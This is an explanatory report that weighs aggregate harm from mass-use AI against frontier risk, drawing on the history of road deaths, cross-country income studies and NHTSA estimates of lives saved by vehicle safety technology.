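# Harm from Widely Deployed AI, Frontier Risk and the History of Road Deaths

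## What is being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a mass-market product. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), one billion people use ChatGPT each week. A technology with that many users can do a lot of harm even if it very rarely goes wrong. Motor vehicles are the familiar precedent. Road deaths rose for decades as cars spread, and later fell in rich countries. Unlike cars, AI also raises the worry that a single failure or misuse of a very capable system could be a catastrophe, and many safety researchers work on that risk. The two questions are whether the history of road deaths is any guide to AI, and whether the concern with catastrophe leads people to neglect everyday harm.

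*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) is one of the plainer statements of the everyday worry. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. One threat it describes is a mass of mistakes that are "individually small, but in aggregate massive". Carlini argued that firms would give AI systems jobs that people would do better, either because the systems are cheap and tireless or because managers believe the hype and expect too much of them. People who are out of their depth usually admit it and then learn, but Carlini wrote that the AI systems of early 2025 did neither.

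Carlini was not much worried about a single failure costing billions, on the assumption that firms would guard against it, but found a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people "entirely plausible". That is roughly two to five dollars each, a loss that few people would notice, let alone report. The billion is an illustration, not an estimate, and a few dollars per person is trivial beside what many users gain. Carlini's other cases are worse. They include tenants and job applicants whom a screening model wrongly rejects and who cannot find out why.

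The essay also compares these harms with human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Carlini argues that such outcomes are less likely than the everyday harms and would come after them, and that rules made for the everyday harms could later be extended to cover them. The argument depends on having time to do this, and Carlini concedes that it would fail if AI went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks.

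### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, including unreleased ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, defines it similarly. *Mid-capability AI* means systems below the frontier that are cheap and reliable enough for mass use. Neither term refers to a fixed level of capability, which complicates the comparison later in this report.

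*Diffusion* is the process by which a technology comes into use across an economy. In an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish it from invention, innovation and adoption, which people often confuse with it. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, while diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI come far more from deployment than from development.

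*Deployment-stage harm* is harm that arises in real use and depends on the users, the setting and the product's design as well as on the model. The setting mattered for Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations. Tests of short exchanges were unlikely to reveal this fault, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the developers had not expected anyone to talk to Sydney for more than a handful of turns.

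*Exposure* is how much people use a technology, measured for example by miles driven, conversations held or decisions made. A count of users is a poor substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. For roads, it is usually measured in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. AI has no unit of exposure as suitable as the mile is for driving, because one "use" may be a question about a recipe or a decision on a mortgage.

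### The harm identity

*Aggregate harm* is total harm across all uses, and it follows from the definitions that

aggregate harm = exposure × harm rate × average severity.

This decomposition makes no prediction. It is useful because calling a system dangerous then requires specifying which of the three terms is large.

A hypothetical chatbot that answers a billion questions a day and makes a harmful error once in a million answers causes 1,000 harmful events a day. A specialised system that makes a harmful error once in a thousand uses, but is used only 10,000 times a day, causes ten. The specialised system is a thousand times riskier per use, but it does a hundredth of the harm if the events are equally bad. If each event cost its victim $500, the chatbot would cause losses of $500,000 a day and the specialised system $5,000.

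The proviso about severity matters a lot. At those prices the chatbot does about $180 million of harm a year, so a single billion-dollar accident with the specialised system would do more harm than the chatbot does in five years. A small chance of an extremely large loss is called a *tail risk*. When a system carries a tail risk, its average severity may depend almost entirely on an event that has not happened yet and so does not appear in the record of past harm. The identity alone therefore favours neither the people who worry about mass use nor those who worry about the frontier.

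Aggregate harm can rise even as a product becomes safer, because growth in exposure can outweigh reductions in harm rate and severity. If exposure grows by 50% a year, harm rate times severity must fall by more than a third each year for aggregate harm to fall.

One product launch in August 2026 changed two of the terms at once. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family at the time, the default for people who use ChatGPT without paying, and announced unlimited text chats for them, which increases exposure. On an internal test with financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common than with the previous default, GPT-5.5 Instant. If harm fell in the same proportion, use would have to grow to about 2.6 times its previous level to cancel the gain. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the launch,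 reports that Luna's error rates fell by only about 30% on two other sets of prompts. At that rate, growth in use of around 43% would cancel the gain. These estimates are rough at best, because a factual error does not always cause harm, and OpenAI warns that it chose difficult prompts whose error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Averages across different kinds of use can also mislead. Suppose that 1% of the invented chatbot's questions are medical, and that its answers are harmful 50 times in a million for medical questions and 0.5 times in a million for all others. The overall rate is then about one in a million. Engineers halve both rates, but users come to trust the product and medical questions grow to 10% of the total. The overall harm rate nearly triples, although both kinds of answer have become safer. Interpreting a trend in AI harm therefore requires knowing what people were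 using the systems for, which is usually harder to find out than how many people were using them.

### The line between frontier and mid-capability

The models in mass use are themselves improving fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single capability index. In the data that Epoch AI drew on 1 September 2026, the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Some of the scores:

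| Model | Release | Place in the market | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | frontier model of its day | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | highest-scoring release of 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | ChatGPT default until August 2026 | 143.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | free ChatGPT default from August 2026 | 156.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | highest score in the data | 162.5 |

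GPT-5.5 Instant and o1 have similar scores, within the margins of error. Luna scores well above any model from 2024. According to Epoch's trend line, the frontier passed Luna's score in January 2026, about seven months before free users got the model. The model it replaced was almost a year and a half behind the frontier. Free users have probably caught up by less than this in practice, because Epoch scored the July release while ChatGPT runs a later variant, and because scores depend on how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that is how most people use the product.

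The free model changed again on 8 October 2026, when GPT-6 Luna began to replace GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A gap remains between the free model and the frontier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected in August that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. The company replied that Luna was still better than what those users had before, and both points are true.

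Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, also narrow the gap. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag in hacking skill may be a little longer. After testing a model from June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

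A model in mass use can also carry the tail risks that people associate with the frontier, which blurs the comparison between frontier risk and everyday harm. OpenAI treats Luna, its free default model, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In biology and chemistry, the label covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Luna passed the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests. A dangerous ability that only a few laboratories have today may be in free products, or on private computers, within a year.

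The moving line also makes it harder to build a record of harm. A car changes little while it is on the road, so investigators can learn how a given model year behaves. OpenAI changed the default model for its free users twice between August and October 2026. By the time anyone has counted the harm from a particular AI model, most of its users may have moved to another one.

### Net harm, and harm to whom

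The identity gives *gross harm*, the total harm from the technology. *Net harm* is gross harm minus the harm that the technology prevented. If a medical chatbot injures 1,000 people through bad advice and sends 3,000 others to hospital in time to prevent equally serious injuries, its gross harm is 1,000 injuries and its net harm is minus 2,000. Road statistics measure gross harm, since they don't subtract the patients whom ambulances saved.

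Measuring net harm requires a baseline, and people disagree about which one to use. Depending on the user, the alternative to a chatbot might be a doctor, a search engine or no advice at all. Bengio and colleagues define *marginal risk* as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This measure suits a decision about one release, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk over many releases, because each model may add almost nothing to the risk posed by the one before.

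How much harm we attribute to an AI tool depends heavily on the baseline. For example, Epic, a maker of medical-records software, sold a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One reason was that the model had been trained on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not be available in time. But a missed case is a harm done by the tool only if staff would have caught it otherwise, and we can't tell that from a count of the tool's errors.

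Even a favourable net figure doesn't show how much of the harm falls on *users* and how much on *bystanders*. Users chose the product and can drop it if it serves them badly, while bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car, made no such choice. The applicants and tenants in Carlini's essay are bystanders because the employer or landlord is the customer, and a wrongful rejection may do the customer no harm. Victims of AI-written fraud are also bystanders. Competition gives a company some reason to reduce harm to its users, but much less reason to reduce harm to bystanders.

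### Three claims

The comparison with roads rests on three claims, which can fail separately.

*Wide deployment produces an accident curve.* An accident curve is a rise and later fall in total harm as a technology spreads. In the identity, exposure at first grows faster than harm rate and severity fall, and later they fall faster than exposure grows. The claim matters most for governments with a *diffusion-first strategy*, which prioritize wide adoption of AI over building the most capable model and so raise exposure on purpose. The claim would be wrong if harm from AI stayed low as use grew, or if it rose and never came down.

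*Institutions, and not time alone, lower harm rates.* Harm rates might fall anyway as engineers improve their products and the public gets used to them. If so, governments could wait. We can credit institutions only if harm fell sooner or further where they acted than in similar places where they did not. A drop in deaths that began when a law passed is weak evidence of that.

*Safety work that focuses on the frontier neglects this harm.* One sign of such a focus is that Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They describe this as a division of labour with a United Nations panel, and they still cover fraud and unreliable systems, so the change is weak evidence of neglect. For the claim to hold, work on frontier models must also do little for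 the people who use cheaper ones. The free version of ChatGPT provides mixed evidence on this point. It has the safeguards that OpenAI designed for the whole GPT-5.6 family, including the more capable models that paying customers use. But the company built its "High" capability safeguards against severe misuse in hacking and biology, and they do not help a person who gets a wrong answer about a medicine.

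## What happened to deaths as motor vehicles spread?

In the United States, road deaths per mile driven peaked in 1909, deaths per person in 1937, and total deaths in 1972. The accident curve plots total deaths, so its peak is 1972, but the two earlier peaks help to explain why the total peaked so late.

The longest series is a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–1995* (1997). Figures from 2014 onwards are in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Some of the years that matter most:

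| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 85 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 270 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1950 | 458 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1995 | 2,423 | 41,770 | 1.72 |
| 2014 | about 3,030 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | about 3,130 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
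| 2025 | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The mileages for 2014 and 2021 are simply deaths divided by the rate.

### Three American curves

Between 1909 and 1972, the death rate per mile driven fell by 90%, but the number of deaths rose 47-fold because Americans drove almost 500 times as far. By 1995, the rate had fallen by another 61% and deaths were a quarter below their peak.

The curve for deaths per person lies between the other two. It peaked in 1937 at 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people and stood at 13.4 in 2023, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. In 1937 a mile of driving was less than a third as deadly as it had been in 1909, but an American's chance of dying on the road in a given year was the highest it has ever been. Whether cars seemed to be getting safer therefore depended on whether deaths were measured per mile or per person.

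The early figures are uncertain. The National Safety Council dates the first estimate of miles driven to 1923, so the earlier mileages in the FHWA table are presumably later reconstructions. Even for 1923, one source gives a rate of 18.65 and the other 21.02. The FHWA rate also doubles between 1904 and 1909, which might reflect bad records as much as bad driving. The peak of 45.33 is therefore best treated as a rough figure, but the long fall from the 1920s onwards is much more reliable.

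The series also has a break in 1976, when the official count narrowed to people who died within 30 days of a crash. This makes the fall since 1972 look a little larger than it was, but deaths fell under both definitions, by 18% between 1972 and 1975 and by another 8% between 1976 and 1995. The count hardly changed between 1975 (45,500) and 1976 (45,523). The 2023 figures show roughly how much definitions can matter. The National Safety Council, which works from national death records, counted 44,762 deaths, 9% more than NHTSA, whose count covers only crashes on public roads and keeps the 30-day limit.

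Road deaths per head level off whenever people drive more each year and each mile gets safer at about the same pace, so a plateau doesn't require the public to have settled on a death toll it will tolerate. The physicist Theodore Modis (2024) argued that the American public did settle on one. In *American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns*, he fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the road death data and argued that the rate levelled off at about 22.5 per 100,000 in the mid-1920s. He attributed its movement around that level over the next half century to society tightening its laws when deaths rose and relaxing them when deaths fell. The evidence for this is weak. The 1937 peak was 37% above the supposed equilibrium. Modis attributes the later fall mostly to people flying between cities instead of driving, but the miles that Americans drove nearly doubled between 1972 and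 1995.

### The turning point

The identity from the previous section becomes simpler for road deaths. Every event is a death, so severity is constant and drops out:

deaths = miles driven × deaths per mile.

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, provided one uses logarithmic rates (the change in the natural logarithm, divided by the number of years). Therefore

growth in deaths = growth in miles + growth in deaths per mile.

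The second term on the right is usually negative. Total deaths fall only when deaths per mile fall faster than miles grow.

The same sum explains the order of the three peaks. Growth in total miles is population growth plus growth in miles per person. Deaths per mile start to fall as soon as driving gets safer. Deaths per person fall only when deaths per mile fall faster than miles per person grow, and total deaths fall only when deaths per mile fall faster than total miles grow. In a country where population and miles per person are both growing, total deaths are therefore always the last to fall.

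A few unusual years show how miles driven and deaths per mile each affect total deaths. Between 1941 and 1943, with the country at war, miles fell by 38% and deaths by 40%, while the rate per mile barely changed. In 1938, miles were flat, and the rate and deaths both fell by 18%. In 2020, during the pandemic, Americans drove about 11% fewer miles, but the rate rose by 21%, so deaths went up.

Over longer periods, the annual growth rates are as follows (rounding means that they don't always add exactly):

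| Period | Miles | Deaths per mile | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–1972 | +9.8% | −3.7% | +6.1% |
| 1923–1972 | +5.5% | −3.2% | +2.3% |
| 1950–1972 | +4.6% | −2.3% | +2.3% |
| 1972–1995 | +2.8% | −4.1% | −1.2% |
| 1995–2025 | +1.1% | −1.5% | −0.4% |

Comparing the first and fourth rows, deaths per mile fell only slightly faster after 1972 than before (4.1% a year against 3.7%), whereas traffic growth dropped from 9.8% a year to 2.8%. On this comparison, slower traffic growth accounts for about 95% of the change from rising to falling deaths. Driving had been getting safer for decades before 1972, and traffic growth then slowed enough for total deaths to fall.

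But that figure depends heavily on the starting year. There were hardly any cars in 1909, and no technology can keep growing as fast as it does from almost nothing. Slower traffic growth explains about 75% of the turn if the comparison starts in 1923, and only about half if it starts in 1950. The 1950 comparison seems the fairest, because car ownership was already common in both periods. It also implies that neither slower traffic growth nor safer driving would have stopped deaths from rising on its own. Deaths would have kept rising by about 0.5% a year if traffic after 1972 had kept growing at its 1950–72 pace, and by about 0.6% a year if the rate had kept falling at its old pace.

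This arithmetic assumes the two terms are independent, but they may not be. The statistician R. J. Smeed showed in 1949 that deaths per vehicle tend to be lower where there are more vehicles per person, partly because people who would have been pedestrians are in cars instead. Faster traffic growth after 1972 might therefore also have made the rate fall faster, in which case the estimates above would overstate the effect of the slowdown.

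### The stall of the 1960s

Deaths per mile fell by 3.5% a year from 1950 to 1961, when the rate reached 4.92, but it then rose to 5.50 in 1966 and was still 5.18 in 1969. Driving therefore became no safer for eight years in the country with the most driving experience. This is the best evidence that harm per mile does not simply decline with time as engineers and drivers gain experience, although the table might suggest a steady decline of 2% to 4% a year.

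Traffic grew by about 4.6% a year between 1961 and 1969, hardly faster than in the 1950s (4.3%). But deaths rose by 52% over those eight years, to 55,043, after rising by only 9% in the previous eleven. If the death rate had kept falling as it did in the 1950s, about 39,000 people would have died on American roads in 1969, some 16,000 fewer than actually did.

After 1969, deaths per mile began falling quickly again. Between 1969 and 1973 they dropped by 5.2% a year while traffic grew by 5.3% a year, so total deaths stayed flat. Americans were adding miles faster than they had in the 1950s, so the renewed fall in deaths per mile ended the rise in total deaths. Traffic growth slowed a little later, which helped turn the plateau into a decline. The first federal vehicle-safety law, passed in 1966, is an obvious possible cause of the fall in deaths per mile, but the timing alone doesn't prove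 it.

The decline was also uneven. Deaths fell by 9,000 in 1974, climbed back above 51,000 by 1979, fell to 42,589 in 1983, rose to 47,087 in 1988 and fell to 39,230 in 1992. Someone looking at any five years of this record could easily have misjudged the long-term trend.

### Is it the same elsewhere?

In most rich countries, deaths per person and per kilometre began to fall in the early 1970s, at about the same time as total deaths in the United States. Elsewhere, death rates were still rising. *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, a World Bank working paper by Kopits and Cropper (2003), compared deaths per person in 1975 and 1998. The rate fell by 63% in Canada, 58% in Sweden and 27% in the United States, but rose by 79% in India and 243% in China.

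Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper, both economists, wanted to know whether income explains this pattern. Studies of pollution had found that air and water often get dirtier as a poor country grows and cleaner once it is rich, a pattern that economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Kopits and Cropper looked for the same shape in road deaths, using data from 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. Their equation has the form

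ln(deaths per person) = country constant + time trend + f(ln income per person).

The country constant absorbs whatever is permanently different about a country, so the estimated effect of income comes from each country's own history and not from comparing, say, Greece with Indonesia. It also corrects for undercounting if a country always misses the same share of its deaths. But if a country gets better at counting as it grows richer, some of the apparent rise in deaths is due to better counting, and the constant does not correct for that.

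The paper estimates the function f both as a quadratic and as a spline, which is a chain of straight segments, here one for each of ten income bands. In the paper's preferred spline models, deaths per person peak at an income of about $6,100 if all countries share one time trend and about $8,600 if each region has its own. These are 1985 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Norway and the United Kingdom reached about $9,400 in 1974.

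The peaks at $6,100 and $8,600 are less precise than they look. The spline models are made of straight segments, so they can only peak at a joint between segments, and the two values are neighbouring joints. In three of the four spline models, the slope between them is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are consistent with deaths per person rising until around $6,000, staying roughly level, and falling after about $9,000. The quadratic models give peaks ranging from $4,800 to $10,800.

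Kopits and Cropper then split deaths per person into two parts:

deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle.

The analysis uses the number of vehicles rather than distance travelled because too few countries had reliable figures for distance. Vehicles per person keep rising with income, but more and more slowly. Deaths per vehicle fall steeply once income passes about $1,200, and are down to a third by $4,400. Deaths per person peak where these two effects cancel. The same condition defined the American turning point, but with miles instead of vehicles and time instead of income.

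Just below the peak in deaths per person, at incomes of roughly $5,000 to $7,000, a 1% rise in income goes with 1.19% more vehicles per person and 1.04% fewer deaths per vehicle, so deaths per person still rise. Between about $7,000 and $9,000, the figures are 0.82% and 0.88%, so deaths per person barely change. Just above that, they are 0.19% and 1.14%, and deaths per person fall quickly. Kopits and Cropper attribute the turn to the falling death rate per vehicle, since vehicle ownership never declines. Nothing else could bring deaths down, but the growth in vehicles changes more around the peak, and it nearly stops. The cross-country evidence looks a lot like the American evidence from 1950 onwards, in which steady improvement in safety shows up in the total when the market begins to saturate.

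Richer countries also have better hospitals and stricter laws, and the model cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of income, so these results don't show that income is a cause. Where the population is growing, total deaths peak later than deaths per person.

### How the forecast turned out

Kopits and Cropper also forecast that, if the policies of 1963 to 1999 continued, road deaths would rise by 66%, from 723,000 in 2000 to 1.204 million in 2020. They expected deaths to fall by 28% in high-income countries and rise by 83% in the rest. They did not expect India's death rate to peak until 2042.

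The World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated 1.19 million deaths for 2021, within about 1% of the forecast. The forecast was impressively close, but partly by luck, because it started too low and rose too fast, and the two errors cancelled out in 2020. WHO's 2018 status report, which Modis cites, put the world death rate at around 18 per 100,000 people throughout 2000 to 2016. With about 6.1 billion people in the world in 2000, that means roughly 1.1 million deaths that year, far above the paper's 723,000. On WHO's figures, deaths rose by about 8% between 2000 and 2021, compared with 66% in the forecast.

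The low starting point probably comes from the correction for unreported deaths. Kopits and Cropper added 25% in developing countries and called this conservative, at a time when one study had put China's true toll 42% above the official one. They also covered only 156 countries, with 92% of the world's people. They had good reason to reject the main rival forecast, from *The Global Burden of Disease* (1996), which put deaths at 1.39 million in 2000 and 2.34 million in 2020. Its figure for sub-Saharan Africa was based on data from South Africa, which had by far the highest reported death rate in the region, and its 2020 forecast was nearly double what WHO later found. Both forecasts were badly wrong, though, in projecting growth of about two thirds over the two decades.

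The projection was meant to hold only if policies stayed the same, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the model. It may also have been too cautious about growth. It assumed that incomes in East Asia would rise by 5.1% a year, but incomes in China rose considerably faster, which under the model would bring China's turning point forward. The result is still a reason for caution about using the road curve as a guide to something else, because a careful model with 37 years of data got the shape of the curve roughly right for rich countries but was far off about the pace of change worldwide.

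### The world since 2011

WHO published new figures on 20 July 2026. PAHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), the copy posted by WHO's regional office for the Americas, says that the global *rate* of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025. The summary in WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) says instead that "road traffic deaths" declined by 21%, and the Associated Press repeated this as a fall in the number of deaths in Stobbe (2026), *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%*.

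The 21% fall in the death rate is correct. The International Road Assessment Programme, a road-safety charity, first ran the story under the 21% headline and later changed it to 9%. The revised text of its *WHO new data* reports that deaths fell by 9% and deaths per head of population by 21%. *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration*, from Global NCAP, which crash-tests cars, gives the same figures. The two figures are also consistent, since they imply that the world's population grew by about 15% over the period, close to the actual growth.

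Road deaths worldwide fell from about 1.27 million in 2011 to 1.16 million in 2025, while the number of motor vehicles rose by more than a billion. If WHO is right, global road deaths have peaked, and earlier than Kopits and Cropper expected.

WHO's release also lists changes by region, apparently for the decade to 2021. Road deaths fell by 36% in Europe, 15% in the Western Pacific and 2% in South-East Asia, but rose by 17% in Africa. Africa's population grew by more than 17% over that decade, so the risk to each person there may have fallen even though total deaths rose.

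The most detailed evidence on poorer countries comes from van der Lubbe, Moberg and colleagues (2026), in *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023*, a study in *The Lancet Public Health* that covers 204 countries and territories. It puts deaths in 2023 at 1.34 million, somewhat above WHO's figures, but with an uncertainty range of 1.04 to 1.58 million that easily includes them. More than 90% of these deaths were in low- and middle-income countries. By income group, after adjusting for differences in age:

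| Income group | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2023 | Change since 1990 | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.5 | −61% | −63% to −59% |
| Upper-middle | 13.2 | −55% | −67% to −26% |
| Lower-middle | 19.1 | −1% | −29% to +44% |
| Low | 43.8 | +16% | −22% to +86% |

Road deaths have fallen almost as far in the upper-middle group, which includes China, as in the rich countries. The two poorer groups had no detectable change over 33 years, but deaths there may have risen or fallen. The lower-middle estimate is consistent with both a fall of a quarter and a rise of a third. Where a country has few death records, van der Lubbe and colleagues estimate deaths with a statistical model that uses, among other things, the country's general level of development. Their figures for the poorest countries are therefore weak evidence about how road deaths vary with development, because the model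 already includes an assumption about that relationship.

The study's ranking reverses for injuries. High-income countries have the highest rate of road injuries, 858 per 100,000 people a year, against 559 in low-income countries. Combined with the death rates, that is about one death for every 114 injuries in rich countries and one for every 13 in poor ones. Some of that gap may come from minor injuries that go unrecorded in poor countries, but much of it is probably real, since the same study finds that head injuries in poorer countries are more often severe. In the harm identity, rich countries have reduced both average severity and the number of crashes per mile, which a count of deaths alone can't separate.

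### Back up again in the United States

A falling death rate can rise again, as the American one did after reaching a record low of 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014. Over the next two years deaths rose by 15%, and only about a third of that increase came from extra driving. Deaths then fell to 36,355 in 2019 before rising 19% to 43,230 in 2021. Americans drove less in 2021 than in 2019, so the entire increase came from a higher death rate per mile.

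The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the second rise, but it can't explain the first. The reversal also doesn't look like a general feature of rich countries. Van der Lubbe and colleagues found a significant increase in the death rate between 2010 and 2023 in only six countries, including the United States (13%) and Ghana (49%). American incomes were far above all the turning points in Kopits and Cropper's models, which suggests that death rates can rise again after a country passes such a point.

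Deaths have since come down. NHTSA estimates 36,640 for 2025, after 15 consecutive quarters of year-over-year decline. NHTSA's *First Half 2026 Traffic Deaths Hit Near-Record Low* reports 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, down from 17,175 a year earlier. The rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02, while driving increased by 0.8%. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second, so 1.02 is not directly comparable with the full-year figure of 1.10. Progress may be slowing, since deaths in the second quarter were only 0.2% lower than a year before. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports a higher count, 18,460, but a similar decline of 2%.

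Even after this recovery, the death rate per mile driven was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2014. It had gone eleven years without net improvement, longer than the stall of the 1960s. Between 1995 and 2014 the rate had fallen by about 2.5% a year. If that decline had continued, about 27,000 people would have died on American roads in 2025, roughly 9,000 fewer than NHTSA's estimate.

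## Which institutions reduced road deaths, and by how much?

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) found that the death rate per mile for people inside American cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles and seat belts account for about half of that fall. The rest came from some mixture of better roads, fewer young drivers, less drink-driving and better medicine, and researchers have had much less success separating their effects. Most of the gain from vehicles came after 1983, long after total deaths had peaked, so the federal vehicle standards better explain why deaths stayed down than why they stopped rising.

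### Licences and traffic law

For the first sixty years of motoring, safety policy was mostly about drivers. Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing them in 1903, and South Dakota was the last state to do so, in 1954. States and cities also introduced speed limits, traffic signals and police patrols. Deaths per mile fell throughout this period, but states were also paving their roads and drivers were gaining experience. Comparing states that introduced licensing at different times might have helped separate its effects from these other changes, but there are almost no reliable mileage figures for the early decades.

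The best reason to think that licensing matters is indirect. *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?* (Kopits and Cropper, 2008) reports that in virtually every country, people aged 15 to 24 die on the roads at a higher rate than any other age group. This is a good reason to control who may drive and when, but it doesn't show that any particular licensing test saved lives.

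The effect of speed limits is also hard to isolate. Congress imposed a national limit of 55 miles per hour at the start of 1974, and road deaths fell by about 9,000 that year. But an energy crisis also changed how much people drove and probably how fast, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the limit.

### Nader and the 1966 acts

Deaths per mile equal crashes per mile multiplied by the average number of deaths per crash. Licensing and traffic law mostly affect the number of crashes. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers and the government had neglected the number of deaths per crash. Drivers will always make mistakes, and they are often injured in a "second collision", when the body hits the steering column, the dashboard or the road a moment after the car has hit something. Engineers can make the second collision survivable without improving anybody's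 driving. According to ABC 17 News, Nader also criticised the government for lax standards under which drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident.

Nader's best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, which he thought handled dangerously. Federal tests later found that it handled about as well as comparable cars of its time. But his argument that cars should be designed so that people survive crashes didn't depend on the Corvair, and that part of his book remained influential.

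Congress passed two road safety laws in 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles. The Highway Safety Act required states to run safety programmes covering areas such as driver licensing and emergency care. The agencies that administered these laws became NHTSA in 1970.

The first vehicle standards took effect in January 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main features that became mandatory in the 1960s: seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The brakes help prevent crashes, while the other four features protect people during a crash, as Nader had argued cars should.

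Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the government does not approve each model before it goes on sale. Recalls are therefore important, because some defects only appear on the road. The 1966 act required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, and since 1974 they have also had to repair the defects for free. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) includes the recall of tens of millions of Takata airbags, whose inflators could explode and throw metal at the driver. Kahane's estimates of lives saved do not include recalls.

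### How many lives did safer vehicles save?

Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated how many more people would have died if vehicles had kept the safety equipment of the 1950s and nobody had worn a seat belt. He worked backwards from the number of people who did die, using earlier NHTSA studies that had measured the effect of each technology. Those studies usually compared cars built just before and just after a model received the technology.

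Kahane gives a worked example. Suppose that 381 drivers died in head-on collisions, all wearing belts, in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Airbags prevent 25.3% of deaths among belted drivers in such crashes, so without airbags 381 ÷ (1 − 0.253) = 510 drivers would have died. Belts prevent 42%, so without belts the figure would have been 510 ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 879. The steering columns prevent 12.1%, so with 1960 equipment it would have been 1,000. In general,

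deaths without the equipment = actual deaths ÷ [(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × (1 − e₃) …],

where each e is the fraction of deaths that one technology prevents. The equipment in the example saved 619 drivers. Kahane calls the method "a leap of faith" in one respect, because nobody can identify these 619 people. They appear in no record of fatal crashes, since they survived.

The total is the same whichever technology Kahane removes first, but the division of credit is not. In the example, 129 of the 619 lives go to airbags, because airbags came last, when the other equipment had already saved about half of the potential victims. If airbags prevented 25.3% of deaths whatever else was in the car, and Kahane had removed them last, they would have received credit for 253. The figures for individual technologies are therefore partly a matter of convention:

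| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 13% |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7% |
| Stronger door locks, latches and hinges | 42,135 | 7% |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% |
| Side-impact protection, including side airbags | 32,288 | 5% |
| Better brakes | 18,350 | 3% |
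| Child seats | 9,891 | 2% |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 1% |
| Everything else in the model | 17,631 | 3% |
| **Total** | **613,501** | |

The number of lives saved each year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. In 2012, 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks, and Kahane estimates that 49,214 would have died with the old equipment.

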